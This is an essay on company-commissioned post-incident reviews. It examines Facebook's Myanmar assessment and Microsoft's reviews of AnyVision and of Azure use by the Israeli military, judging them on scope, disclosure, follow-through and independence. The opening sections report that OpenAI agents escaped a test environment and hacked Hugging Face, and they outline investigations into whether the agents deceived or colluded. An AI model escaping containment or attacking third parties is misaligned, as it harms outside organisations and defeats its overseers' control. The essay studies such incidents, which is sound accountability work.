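# Company-commissioned post-incident assessments and what their record means for frontier AI

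## What is a company-commissioned post-incident assessment?

A company-commissioned post-incident assessment is a review of a harm or incident by outsiders whom the company under review chose and let in, whether or not it paid them. The outsiders may be consultants, lawyers, security specialists or researchers. In 2018, for example, Facebook published a consultancy's assessment of the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar. A newer example comes from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to investigate, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk,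 Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

A commissioned assessment differs from an internal investigation, which the company's employees carry out. It also differs from an inquiry by a regulator, court or safety board, whose investigators the company does not choose. The company gives commissioned reviewers permission to see material that the public cannot, and it makes decisions at every stage of their work.

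### The stages, and what the company decides at each

Some reviews follow a sudden event such as a hack, and others follow a demand from investors or campaigners. In June 2021 a Catholic religious order filed a shareholder resolution asking Microsoft for an outside assessment of its contracts with police, immigration authorities and other government bodies. Microsoft agreed that October and the shareholders withdrew the resolution, according to *Microsoft’s 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*, a critique by Open MIC, a civil society group that had helped to draft the resolution. The company usually decides whether to commission a review, because the law seldom requires one. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) that California officials judged the Hugging Face hack to fall below the state's threshold for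 mandatory reporting. European Union rules do not require an independent external investigation of such incidents.

The company then picks the reviewer, and that choice largely determines the method. A law firm, a security company and a human rights consultancy would each produce a different kind of document about the same incident.

The company and the reviewer next agree on the terms of engagement, which set the reviewer's questions, dates, access, payment and right to publish. The most important part is the scope, meaning the questions, period, products and evidence that the reviewer may examine. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), by the consultancy BSR, makes "define the scope" the first of its seven steps, so the company and the reviewer set the scope before anyone has gathered information, when they know least about what it will include or leave out. Fortune's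 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers in that case to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. The researchers write that the dates in scope began on June 26, but that they looked mostly at that one week in July.

The company decides which files, systems and employees the reviewer can access when collecting evidence. The reviewer cannot compel anyone to hand over a document or answer a question, but it can talk to people outside the company. For the Microsoft assessment, the law firm Foley Hoag read the company's policies and internal documents and interviewed Microsoft staff, investors, human rights groups (including Open MIC) and individuals inside government agencies.

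The company normally sees a draft before publication. BSR treats feedback on drafts as a routine part of the job. Such feedback is useful because outsiders can misread internal documents and some details would help an attacker. Redaction, the removal of specific information from a report, is easy to confuse with editorial control, the power to decide what the report says. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from the METR and Redwood report. It also gave further feedback, and Wijk and colleagues disclose that they edited "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. An agreement that mentions only redaction can therefore still let the company influence the report through feedback, even where the reviewers have the final say.

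The company often decides whether the public sees the whole report, a summary or nothing, and when. BSR wrote in February 2025 that it and others had carried out many standalone human rights assessments of AI for companies, and that no company had published one in full. The closest was an executive summary of a 2019 assessment for Google. In *G4. Impact assessment*, a benchmark for scoring technology companies, Ranking Digital Rights gives credit for having an accredited outsider vouch for an assessment. It does not expect companies to publish detailed results, because it says a thorough assessment contains sensitive information. Companies can also publish later than promised, as Microsoft did when it released its report in June 2023 after first promising it for late 2022.

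After publication, the company accepts some recommendations, perhaps declines others, and assigns money and staff to the ones it accepts. The last stage is to check later what the company has done. This stage is the easiest to leave out because the reviewer's contract has usually ended by then. Unless the terms of engagement provide for a return visit, only the company knows what it has done. Open MIC ended its critique by asking Microsoft to publish a timeline for the recommendations and its progress on them.

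### Four kinds of review

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a study of how a company's activities affect people's human rights. Consultancies do most of these assessments, though some law firms do them too. Reviewers rely largely on interviews, internal documents and outside research, then rank harms by severity and make recommendations. Many assessments are done before a product goes on sale. In a retrospective assessment, the reviewer identifies harms that have already occurred.

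In a law firm inquiry, lawyers hired by the company or its board review emails and other records and question employees to find out who knew what and when, and whether anyone broke the law or company policy. The distinctive feature is legal privilege, the rule that lets a company withhold from courts and opponents its communications with its lawyers and some work that others do for those lawyers. Privilege lets a company get a candid account of bad news, but it also gives the company a reason to publish little, since disclosure can forfeit the protection. The question under investigation and the privilege define this type of review, so a law firm can also carry out other types. The law firm Foley Hoag, for example, did a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) for Microsoft.

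In a technical or forensic review, security specialists examine logs, code and system configurations to establish how an intruder got in, what the intruder touched and which safeguards failed. OpenAI states in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Validation is narrower than investigation because the adviser starts from the company's account of events and checks it.

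The AI evaluator's investigation is the newest kind. An AI agent can do damage that no person ordered, and investigators cannot learn why from server logs alone. Their main evidence is the transcript, which records one agent's actions during a run and, where the company kept it, its written reasoning. The Decoder, in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, lists what METR thinks a proper inquiry needs. Investigators should establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. They should then look for the root cause, the underlying condition that made the incident possible, such as training runs that rewarded similar behaviour. To do this, METR wants to run the models itself, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search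 the training data. In the most thorough version, investigators would also remove parts of the training data and observe what changes. METR concedes that all this could take weeks or months, and that narrower reviews could supply basic facts sooner.

Human rights assessors have an international standard to work from, but evaluators of AI behaviour do not. Cotra (2026), one of the three Hugging Face investigators, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has "no settled methods" for finding out if more capable AI would attempt to escape or weaken human control. A reader of a report on AI behaviour therefore has to trust the investigators' judgement more than a reader of a financial audit would.

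### What the UN Guiding Principles ask of a company

The HRIA is based on the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed that June. The Principles describe companies' responsibilities to the people whose rights they affect, but create no new legal obligations. They treat assessment as one part of a continuing process in which companies find harms, act on the findings, track the results and communicate them.

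Companies should deal with the most severe harms first, and severity has three components. Scale is how grave the harm is for each person. Scope here means the number of people affected, not the limits of a review. Remediability is whether anything could restore the victims to their previous position or an equivalent one. Assessors often combine severity with the likelihood or frequency of the harm and call the result salience.

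In practice each component gets a rough grade. The National Academies' *How to Conduct a Human Rights Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces a table that a BSR expert gave to participants at a symposium. It grades scope as small if a minority of the relevant population suffers the harm, medium if over half does, and large if a significant part or all of it does. The grade therefore depends heavily on which population the assessor considers relevant. A thousand victims may be most of a village but a tiny share of a social network's users. The participants practised on a journalist's use of an AI model to report on COVID-19. Even with the same table, one group judged the harm from false health information rarely remediable, while another thought a remedy might be possible. BSR itself calls the assessment of human rights impacts "more of an art than a science". The grades express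 judgements in a disciplined way and should not be read as measurements.

The Principles also sort companies by their connection to a harm, and the sorting decides what they owe:

- A company that causes a harm through its own actions or omissions should stop and should help to remedy what it has done.
- A company that contributes to a harm, for instance by making someone else's abuse easier, should end its contribution, use its influence to reduce what remains, and help with the remedy.
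- A company whose products, services or operations are directly linked to a harm through a business relationship, without any contribution of its own, should use whatever influence it has. It does not have to provide a remedy.

So a reviewer who writes "directly linked" where another would have written "contributed" relieves the client of a duty to the victims. The dispute over Microsoft centred on this distinction. Foley Hoag concluded that the company was "at most" directly linked to harms arising from its cloud services. Open MIC replied that Foley Hoag had cited none of the guidance from the B-Tech Project, in which the UN human rights office applies the Principles to technology. Under that guidance, a company may contribute to a harm through how it designs, promotes or sells a product, or by failing to act on risks it should have known about. The omission is a weakness in the assessment,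 but it is less clear whether it changed the conclusion. Open MIC itself says only that a different conclusion is "arguable".

Another requirement is that companies speak directly to the people they may have harmed, allowing for language and other barriers, and turn to independent experts or human rights defenders only where that is impossible. BSR describes direct contact with affected people as challenging and often works through people who can represent their views. The company should also measure whether its response works, using suitable indicators and feedback from inside and outside the company, including from those affected. It should tell outsiders enough to judge whether the response was adequate, though this does not require publishing the assessment itself. Remedy can mean an apology, restitution, compensation, rehabilitation or a guarantee that the harm will not recur, but a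 list of improvements to future products is none of these, though it may be useful.

### Why companies commission reviews, and why critics distrust them

Companies have respectable reasons to bring in outsiders, one of which is to learn from them. According to the National Academies, BSR's assessment of a Google tool for recognising celebrities in video led Google to restrict the tool to professionally filmed media, let celebrities opt out and screen customers before releasing it. That account comes from a BSR employee, and the review preceded any incident, but the changes it describes are concrete. Another reason is speed. Wijk and colleagues began work while OpenAI's own investigation was still running, and they read over a thousand unredacted transcripts that no outsider could have obtained so soon without the company's consent.

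Companies also commission assessments for more self-interested, though hardly disreputable, reasons. According to the United Nations Principles, careful human rights due diligence should help a company answer legal claims by showing that it took every reasonable step, although it will not automatically absolve the company of liability. Reputation is another motive. Microsoft's shareholders dropped their resolution in return for a promise of a review, about twenty months before they could read it.

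Critics distrust these assessments partly because the company makes so many of the decisions described above. It can exclude the months that reflect badly on it, choose a reviewer with a sympathetic method, comment on the draft and publish late. A consultancy that depends on corporate clients also has reason to want the next contract. None of this proves that any particular finding is wrong, and critics often want more of what these reviews produce. Open MIC, for example, supported Foley Hoag's recommendations while rejecting much of its analysis. GovAI similarly argues that limited, voluntary investigations of recent AI incidents identified concrete lessons but were too narrow to settle important questions.

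### Accountability, and four tests

Companies like to present a commissioned review as accountability. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body to which the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. His *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise in an open and responsible organisation. Inviting reviewers in may well show that virtue, but it does not by itself make the company answerable to a forum that can question and judge it.

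Bovens allows the obligation to be self-imposed, and gives voluntary audits as an example. The forum does not have to punish anyone itself. Ombudsmen usually cannot, and rely on parliaments to act on their findings. But he insists that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Transparency alone is not enough either, since nobody in particular may be scrutinising what is disclosed. On this definition, a commissioned assessment can serve accountability if its findings reach someone who can act on them, such as a regulator, a court, investors or the victims.

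Four tests follow, one for each point at which that chain can break.

Scope asks whether the reviewer could examine the conduct that mattered. An actor that selects the questions has explained only the conduct it selected.

Disclosure measures how much of the findings reached people outside the company, and how soon. It matters because a forum cannot question or judge a report it has not seen.

Follow-through is what the company does about the recommendations, and whether anyone outside checks. Here the consequences become visible, or fail to.

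A reviewer is independent if it could reach and publish a judgement the company would not welcome. Payment can affect this, as can how the reviewer was chosen, whether it hopes for further work from the company, and who controls the text. METR and Redwood took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face review, but OpenAI still decided whom to let in and what non-public information they could publish.

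## What did Facebook's Myanmar assessment find and change?

Facebook's 2018 Myanmar assessment is a good first case for the four tests. The company published the whole report, and the United Nations and Amnesty International examined the same events without needing Facebook's permission.

### The violence and the warnings

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in western Myanmar, and the country's governments have long refused them citizenship. On August 25, 2017, a Rohingya armed group attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts, killing twelve members of the security forces. The army responded with what it called "clearance operations" in hundreds of villages. In 2018, a UN fact-finding mission described mass killings and gang rapes, and said an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths was conservative. By mid-August 2018, nearly 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh.

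Myanmar had about 20 million internet users and as many Facebook users, and most phones came with the app already installed. Facebook had no staff there. Local groups had been raising concerns with the company since 2012. *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (Latonero and Agarwal, 2021), a paper from Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, describes activists travelling to Facebook's California headquarters several times between 2015 and 2017. The activists compared what they were seeing on the platform to the radio broadcasts that incited killings in Rwanda.

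In March 2018 the UN mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, said that social media had played a "determining role" in the conflict and that in Myanmar social media meant Facebook, Time reported. BSR began its assessment in May. On August 27 the mission published its main findings and called for military leaders to be prosecuted for genocide. It also called Facebook's response to online hatred "slow and ineffective", according to *U.N. blasts Facebook for being 'slow' to act on Rohingya 'genocide'* (Jamieson and Whittaker, 2018). Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) reports that Facebook admitted the same day that it had been "too slow to act". That month the company banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief. BSR finished the assessment in September, and Facebook published the report on November 5.

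### How BSR worked

BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) draws on company documents, interviews with Facebook employees and consultations with around 60 people and organisations outside the company. Those consulted included human rights defenders, digital rights activists, charities, technology start-ups, trade bodies, government representatives and foreign investors. Staff from BSR, a consultancy, visited Myanmar twice, once to take part in dialogues that Facebook managed and once independently.

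BSR withheld the interviewees' identities for their safety. It also gave no breakdown of the 60, so readers cannot tell how many, if any, were Rohingya. It described no visit to Bangladesh, where hundreds of thousands of the people who had suffered most were living by then. The journalist Stephanie Nebehay reported that the UN mission interviewed 875 victims and witnesses in Bangladesh and other countries. The mission was investigating crimes while BSR was advising a company, so BSR did not necessarily need as many interviews. But under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should speak directly to the people they may have harmed, and the published report does not establish that BSR spoke directly to Rohingya people.

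Facebook paid for the work, and BSR kept editorial control. Facebook reviewed and commented on the report before BSR completed it. Unlike Wijk and colleagues in their later Hugging Face report, BSR did not disclose what changed as a result. BSR also warned that its conclusions were only as reliable as the information Facebook and others had supplied. It had not conducted an audit, and judging whether Facebook's policies worked in practice was outside its scope.

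These terms allowed BSR to criticise Facebook, and to some extent it did. It printed one interviewee's remark that Facebook cared more about its reputation in Washington than about solutions in Myanmar. But BSR's conclusion about responsibility for the violence, the question with the most at stake for the company, suited Facebook, its client. That does not prove that Facebook's money influenced BSR, since BSR applied the same reasoning to internet companies in general.

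### What BSR found and recommended

BSR credited Facebook with greatly expanding free expression in a country that had recently emerged from decades of military rule, but found that it had also become a useful tool for people seeking to incite violence. Posts had been linked to offline violence, although BSR considered the exact relationship "not fully understood". Harassment was driving activists, women and minorities to censor themselves. Most of the local people BSR consulted thought Facebook's content rules were adequate but poorly enforced, and they worried more about physical danger than about the removal of too many posts. BSR attributed much of the problem to weak laws, ethnic conflict and a population new to the internet, and wrote that Facebook's link to human rights violations "should not be overestimated".

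On hate speech and incitement, BSR wrote that Facebook "does not cause or contribute to these risks via its own actions" and was only directly linked to them through its users. This finding, a single sentence in a table, is the most disputed in the assessment. Elsewhere, BSR found that Facebook did contribute to violations of free expression when it removed legitimate posts by mistake. BSR therefore treated wrongly deleting a harmless post as contributing to harm, but not leaving up a post that incited violence.

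That distinction holds only if a failure to act can never count as a contribution. John Ruggie, who drafted the Guiding Principles, disagreed ten days after the report came out. He allowed that a company might unwittingly get even a serious case wrong once or twice, but wrote that a persistent refusal to change "makes the attribution of 'contribution' inescapable", in a passage that Latonero and Agarwal quote. BSR's own report contained evidence of such a refusal. BSR acknowledged six years of warnings from civil society and quoted an interviewee who said Facebook took real action only after an open letter attracted attention, but it never explained why that history left the company merely "linked".

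Because of this classification, BSR recommended that Facebook use its reach to tell victims about any remedies that became available elsewhere. It did not recommend that Facebook provide a remedy itself.

BSR made 29 recommendations in five groups:

- **Governance (4).** Facebook should adopt a stand-alone human rights policy, make senior managers answerable for it, publish regular updates and assess other high-risk countries.
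- **Enforcement of content rules (8).** It should build a team that knew Myanmar, take a stricter line on misinformation that could lead to violence, study how hate speech spread and explore a way to preserve deleted posts as evidence.
- **Engagement and transparency (5).** It should publish enforcement figures for Myanmar, hold public briefings and give evidence to international investigators.
- **Wider change (7).** It should press for legal reform, support digital literacy and fact-checking, and help the country adopt Unicode, the standard way of encoding text.
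- **Future risks and opportunities (5).** It should plan for the 2020 elections and for several political outcomes, including one in which the army sought more power. It should also bring its programme for women entrepreneurs to Myanmar.

Seven of the 29 begin with the word "continue", and BSR acknowledged that Facebook was already well advanced on some of the work.

### What the scope left out

BSR wrote that its priority impacts and recommendations were "focused on the future, rather than the past", and that it had not carried out a fact-finding mission into violations in Myanmar. It therefore did not establish who at Facebook had received the warnings or why the company had done so little about them. Nor did it examine whether News Feed, the system that ranks the posts each user sees, had pushed hateful material to more people. On this subject, it only mentioned that an algorithm ranks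 the feed and suggested research into the spread of hate speech. Douek (2018), in *Facebook's Role in Myanmar*, points out that the former head of the News Feed team had already acknowledged that incentives for sensational headlines could help to spread hatred.

BSR chose this emphasis deliberately. In *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, published alongside the report, it explained that it did not want to "reproduce what was already known" and had asked how it could improve protection in future. That is a reasonable aim for a consultant, but outsiders knew much less about what had happened inside the company than about the posts. The UN mission had asked Facebook for figures on hate speech in Myanmar but did not get them. The mission also urged social media companies to allow an "independent and thorough examination" of how people had used their platforms to incite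 violence, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar*. BSR could not have planned for this request, because it had started work three months before the mission published it. But BSR was better placed than the UN to meet part of the request, because it could interview Facebook's employees and read internal documents.

*Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, accused BSR of sidestepping the UN's findings. It noted that under the Guiding Principles, companies should "identify and assess" harms, while BSR set out to "identify and prioritize" them. This difference in wording is weak evidence of sidestepping, and BSR's own statement about looking to the future is stronger. The post also wrongly claimed that BSR never considered whether Facebook was "directly linked" to harm. BSR said that it was.

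Latonero and Agarwal make a more substantial case. They object that BSR left out both News Feed and the decades of persecution that made the platform so dangerous for the Rohingya. The report supports their objection, since it mentions the Rohingya only in passing, once among minorities without citizenship and once when summarising the UN mission. Latonero and Agarwal argue that these omissions shifted responsibility from Facebook's product to its users, and that an assessment with such gaps can serve as a shield. They slightly overstate their case when they write that BSR did not find that Facebook had contributed to any harm, because they overlook its finding on mistaken removals.

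### Beside the UN mission and Amnesty

Four years later, Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) re-examined the company's own responsibility. Facebook's parent company had by then renamed itself Meta.

| | BSR, 2018 | UN mission, 2018 | Amnesty International, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's part in the violence | People used it to incite violence, but the exact relationship was unclear | Hate speech contributed significantly to a climate receptive to calls for violence, and social media played a significant role | Its algorithms substantially increased the risk of mass violence |
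| Why hatred spread | Malicious users, weak laws, low digital literacy | Propaganda by officials and monks, too few moderators, heavy reliance on Facebook for news | Meta's systems actively promoted hateful content |
| The company's responsibility | Directly linked, without contributing | Its response was slow and ineffective, though recently improved | It knew or should have known, failed to act and substantially contributed |
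| What it should do | Carry out 29 improvements and tell victims about remedies elsewhere | Permit an independent examination, release data for Myanmar and assess volatile countries before entering them | Provide a remedy and extend its human rights checks to its whole business model |

All three agreed that people had used Facebook to spread dangerous hatred, but they disagreed about what the company itself had done. BSR treated a hateful post as the act of the user who wrote it, while Amnesty treated promoting that post as Meta's own act. If Amnesty is right about the algorithms, BSR's reason for finding no contribution by the company fails, because the company itself ranks posts.

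Outsiders still have trouble measuring that effect. In 2025 and 2026, Human Rights Myanmar, a local advocacy group, tried to measure the amplification of hatred but gave up after months of monitoring. Its report *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) attributes this mainly to the lack of data that platforms make available to researchers. BSR's access to the company would therefore have been especially valuable for answering the ranking question.

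### Publication, and what it was worth

The assessment did much better on disclosure. Facebook published it in full within about two months of its completion, with a response to each group of recommendations. The Global Network Initiative, which promotes privacy and free expression in the technology industry and whose members include Facebook, praised the decision in *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). It noted that members do not have to publish such findings in full, and it took no position on the findings themselves. BSR thought that Facebook had set an example for other companies, though the telecoms company Telia had already published full assessments in 2017. Facebook released the report on the evening before the American midterm elections, when, as Douek remarked, the press was busy elsewhere.

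The best-known admission came from Facebook's covering post, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*. In it, Warofka (2018), a Facebook product policy manager, wrote that BSR had concluded "we weren't doing enough" before 2018 to stop people using the platform to incite violence. BSR's report was more guarded than this summary. It attributed the view that earlier efforts fell short to stakeholders and to Facebook itself, and wrote of an "actual or perceived" lack of action.

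BSR also argued for publication because it gave Facebook a clear action plan that outsiders could follow. Douek found the report's tone sympathetic to the company but agreed that it put Facebook on notice, so nobody could claim next time that the risks had been unforeseeable. There is some evidence that the plan was useful to outsiders. In February 2025, Human Rights Myanmar (2025) cited the assessment's support for fact-checking when it criticised Meta's new policies. Because the report was public, a local group could still quote the company's own reviewer against it more than six years later.

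### What Facebook did next

Warofka reported that Facebook had hired 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages, one short of its target for the end of 2018, and had begun removing misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence. In the third quarter of 2018, Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of content for hate speech and found 63% of them before anyone reported them, up from 13% at the end of 2017. That percentage covers only content Facebook acted on, so it doesn't show how much hate speech the company missed.

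These changes are also hard to credit to the assessment. Facebook changed its misinformation policy in July and had announced its target for reviewers by August, while BSR was still working on the assessment. Conversations with BSR may have helped, but so may the UN mission, the press and local campaigners.

Facebook responded less fully to other recommendations. BSR had asked for a human rights policy covering the whole company, separate from its content rules. Warofka described this as a policy on content moderation and wrote that Facebook was "looking into" it. He did not mention a local office, which nearly everyone BSR consulted in Myanmar had wanted, but BSR had advised delaying one because Facebook's ban on the generals had made the country riskier for staff. Facebook published some figures for Myanmar in 2018 and agreed that more would be useful, but by 2026 Human Rights Myanmar found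 that the platforms it studied disclosed no country-specific data on harmful content. Facebook did commission further country assessments, which BSR had recommended and the company had already begun.

The clearest result was that Facebook began sharing evidence with UN investigators. Facebook had started preserving data from the accounts it removed in 2018, and BSR urged it to cooperate with any international investigation. In an August 2020 update to his post, Warofka announced that the company had begun giving that data to the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that collects evidence of serious crimes. In 2024 the mechanism concluded that the army had secretly run a network of pages to stir up fear and hatred of the Rohingya, according to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). Investigators had reviewed 43 Facebook pages and 10,000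 posts from the second half of 2017, but it is unclear how much they relied on Facebook's data. Amnesty International notes that Facebook had faced accusations of withholding evidence from international tribunals.

No outsider had the job of checking the rest of the list. BSR left Facebook's own managers and committees to track progress and wrote that it looked forward to the company's updates.

### Hate speech since the coup

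After the army seized power in February 2021, many of the local organisations that had monitored hate speech closed or turned to other work, so independent evidence for the following years is sparse. In the best recent study, which ran from August 2025 to July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar identified 232 Facebook posts that international law would permit or require a state to restrict. More than half targeted the Rohingya.

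More than half of the 232 posts disappeared before the group reported them. The group credits Facebook's systems, but acknowledges it could not tell whether the company or the people who posted them had deleted them. Reporting the rest had little effect, and more than a third of the original posts were still public after a month. The timing of Facebook's rejections was so regular that the group suspects the company automatically rejected some reports when they reached a deadline, though it could not confirm this.

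The researchers searched for hateful posts rather than drawing a random sample, so the study cannot establish how common such posts are or whether they have become rarer since 2017. It does indicate that Facebook now removes a lot of this material but also misses a lot. Human Rights Myanmar also points to Facebook's own figures, which show a sharp fall in proactive moderation after Mark Zuckerberg announced a policy of "more speech, fewer mistakes" following President Trump's return to office. A global policy change like this could weaken whatever the company built in Myanmar after 2018.

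### Remedy

Rohingya refugees sued Facebook for US$150 billion in late 2021, claiming that it had failed to stem the hate speech directed at them. Amnesty International found the following year that Meta had still provided no effective remedy. It cited schooling as an example of what refugees lacked. The UN put their educational needs for 2022 at US$70.5 million, and donors had funded 1.6% of that.

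In 2026, cases over the army's 2017 operations were still before the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, and the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals. Neither court can therefore order Meta to compensate anyone. The refugees need a court or complaints body with authority over the company, or a voluntary decision by Meta, to get compensation. BSR's finding that Facebook was only "directly linked" does not bind any judge.

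## Who decides what the reviewers may examine?

BSR told its readers that it had not set out to investigate Facebook's past. Companies often say less about a review's scope, which makes a favourable finding hard to interpret. Microsoft, for example, reviewed how the Israeli military used its technology and reported in May 2025 that it had found no breach of its terms of service. Four months later, after journalists had published their own investigation, it cut off some of the military's services.

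### What "no evidence" is worth

A review's scope consists of the question, the dates, the products and customers, and the evidence the reviewer may examine. It also includes whether the reviewer should explain why the harm happened and who was responsible, or only establish the facts. For example, a reviewer asked whether a customer broke the company's rules may never consider whether anyone was hurt.

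All five affect what "we found no evidence" means. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a customer misused a product. If the reviewers would have spotted real misuse nine times out of ten, and never raise false alarms, a clean result should cut the reader's estimate to about 9%. If they would have spotted it only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. Nobody can put exact figures on a real review. But the company can publish the same sentence in both cases, so readers can tell them apart only if they know where the reviewers looked.

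### AnyVision and the choice of question

An earlier Microsoft review shows how much depends on the question reviewers are given. In June 2019 AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company, announced a $74 million investment from a group that included Microsoft's venture capital arm, M12. That autumn NBC News and other outlets reported that AnyVision was surveilling Palestinians throughout the West Bank, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft to sell stake in Israeli company AnyVision*. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, where former US Attorney General Eric Holder led the audit. O'Brien (2020) reported in *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial-recognition startup* that the lawyers had to determine whether AnyVision's uses of its technology complied with Microsoft's principles against facial recognition for mass surveillance. Microsoft promised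 to end the relationship if it discovered any violation, according to Euronews (2019).

According to Biometric Update's *AnyVision facial biometrics not powering mass surveillance in West Bank*, Covington interviewed AnyVision employees and third parties, read company records and technical specifications, watched product demonstrations and visited the company's premises. In March 2020, M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* announced Covington's finding that AnyVision's technology did not power the alleged mass surveillance programme and never had. Covington "could not substantiate a breach" of Microsoft's facial recognition pledge. It also confirmed that border checkpoints used the technology.

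Scanning the faces of people who have to pass through a military checkpoint raises its own human rights questions. But Microsoft had asked the lawyers about mass surveillance, so they could report checkpoint scanning and still find no breach. They also drew on the seller's records and employees, which are a good source on what it sold but a weaker one on what a military did with the product afterwards.

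Microsoft decided to sell its stake anyway and stopped making minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition. M12 explained that such investments do not generally give Microsoft the oversight it has over the use of its own technology. Five years later, Microsoft had to investigate how a military was using Microsoft's technology, and its oversight of that use was also limited.

### The review of May 2025

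In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance. The military could then cross-check the results with its own AI targeting systems. In response to this and other reports, and to employee complaints, Microsoft conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm to do additional fact-finding.

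On May 15 Microsoft (2025) announced that, after interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents, it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in the Gaza conflict. It also had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service or AI code of conduct.

In the same statement Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds, and its reviews covered neither. These are large exclusions for a military customer, which has good reasons to keep its most sensitive work on its own machines. Microsoft published no start or end date for the period it reviewed. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, reported that the company did not name the outside firm, release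 the firm's report, or answer when they asked whether Microsoft or the firm had consulted the Israeli military.

Some employees thought the statement contradicted itself. eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?* (2025) quotes Hossam Nasr, a former employee and an organiser of the protest group No Azure for Apartheid, who objected that Microsoft denied its technology was harming people while admitting it could not see how customers used it. The objection is a little too strong, because a company can truthfully report finding no evidence in the places it searched. But Microsoft went further and said it believed it had abided by its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza, and a search with such large gaps gives only weak support for that belief.

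Nasr also complained that Microsoft had not engaged with his group during the review. The group sent a letter with 1,515 employee signatures, but only hours before the company released its findings. Still, the protesters had been raising the issue for months, and the reviewers were already interviewing dozens of employees and could easily have included some protesters.

### What the journalists supplied

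On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian.

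The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, though the reporters could not tell how much belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft engineers had worked with the unit on a separate area within Azure and, according to one internal document, were in daily contact with it. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used its store of recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

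Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians through its services, and cited the external review as support. The Israeli military denied working with Microsoft on storing or processing data.

The May reviewers could hardly have learned from Microsoft's files how intelligence officers used the recordings. Brad Smith, the company's president, later thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access without breaching customer privacy. But at least some of the evidence was inside the company, since the leaked documents came from Microsoft and some of the 11 sources were Microsoft insiders. AP's earlier reporting had linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel's Access to Cloud and AI Products*, so the reviewers also had a lead. Microsoft has not publicly explained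 why they missed this evidence. They may have searched the wrong records or failed to see the significance of what they read, or employees who knew may have kept quiet.

### Covington's review

On August 15 Microsoft hired the law firm Covington, with technical help from a consulting firm, to review the Guardian's allegations. The digital rights group EFF and five other organisations said Covington had also done the earlier external review. Microsoft does not name the firm that did that review in its statements. The possible conflict of interest concerns the choice of reviewer.

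In May Microsoft had reported on whether anyone had used its technology to harm people, which could involve almost any product. Covington was investigating a more precise question, whether one military unit stored recordings from mass surveillance of civilians on Azure, a use that Microsoft's terms prohibit. This allegation was much easier to investigate because large amounts of storage leave a trail in a supplier's accounts.

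On September 25, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. The evidence included the defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for one unit of the ministry. Microsoft later said that some of the ministry's use violated its terms of service, in a statement reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *International law experts caution Microsoft of potential civil and criminal liability*.

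Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026, and The National reported the outcome that month in *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. The company still did not specify which parts of the Guardian's reporting lacked support, so readers cannot tell whether Covington disproved the remaining allegations, failed to settle them or never examined them.

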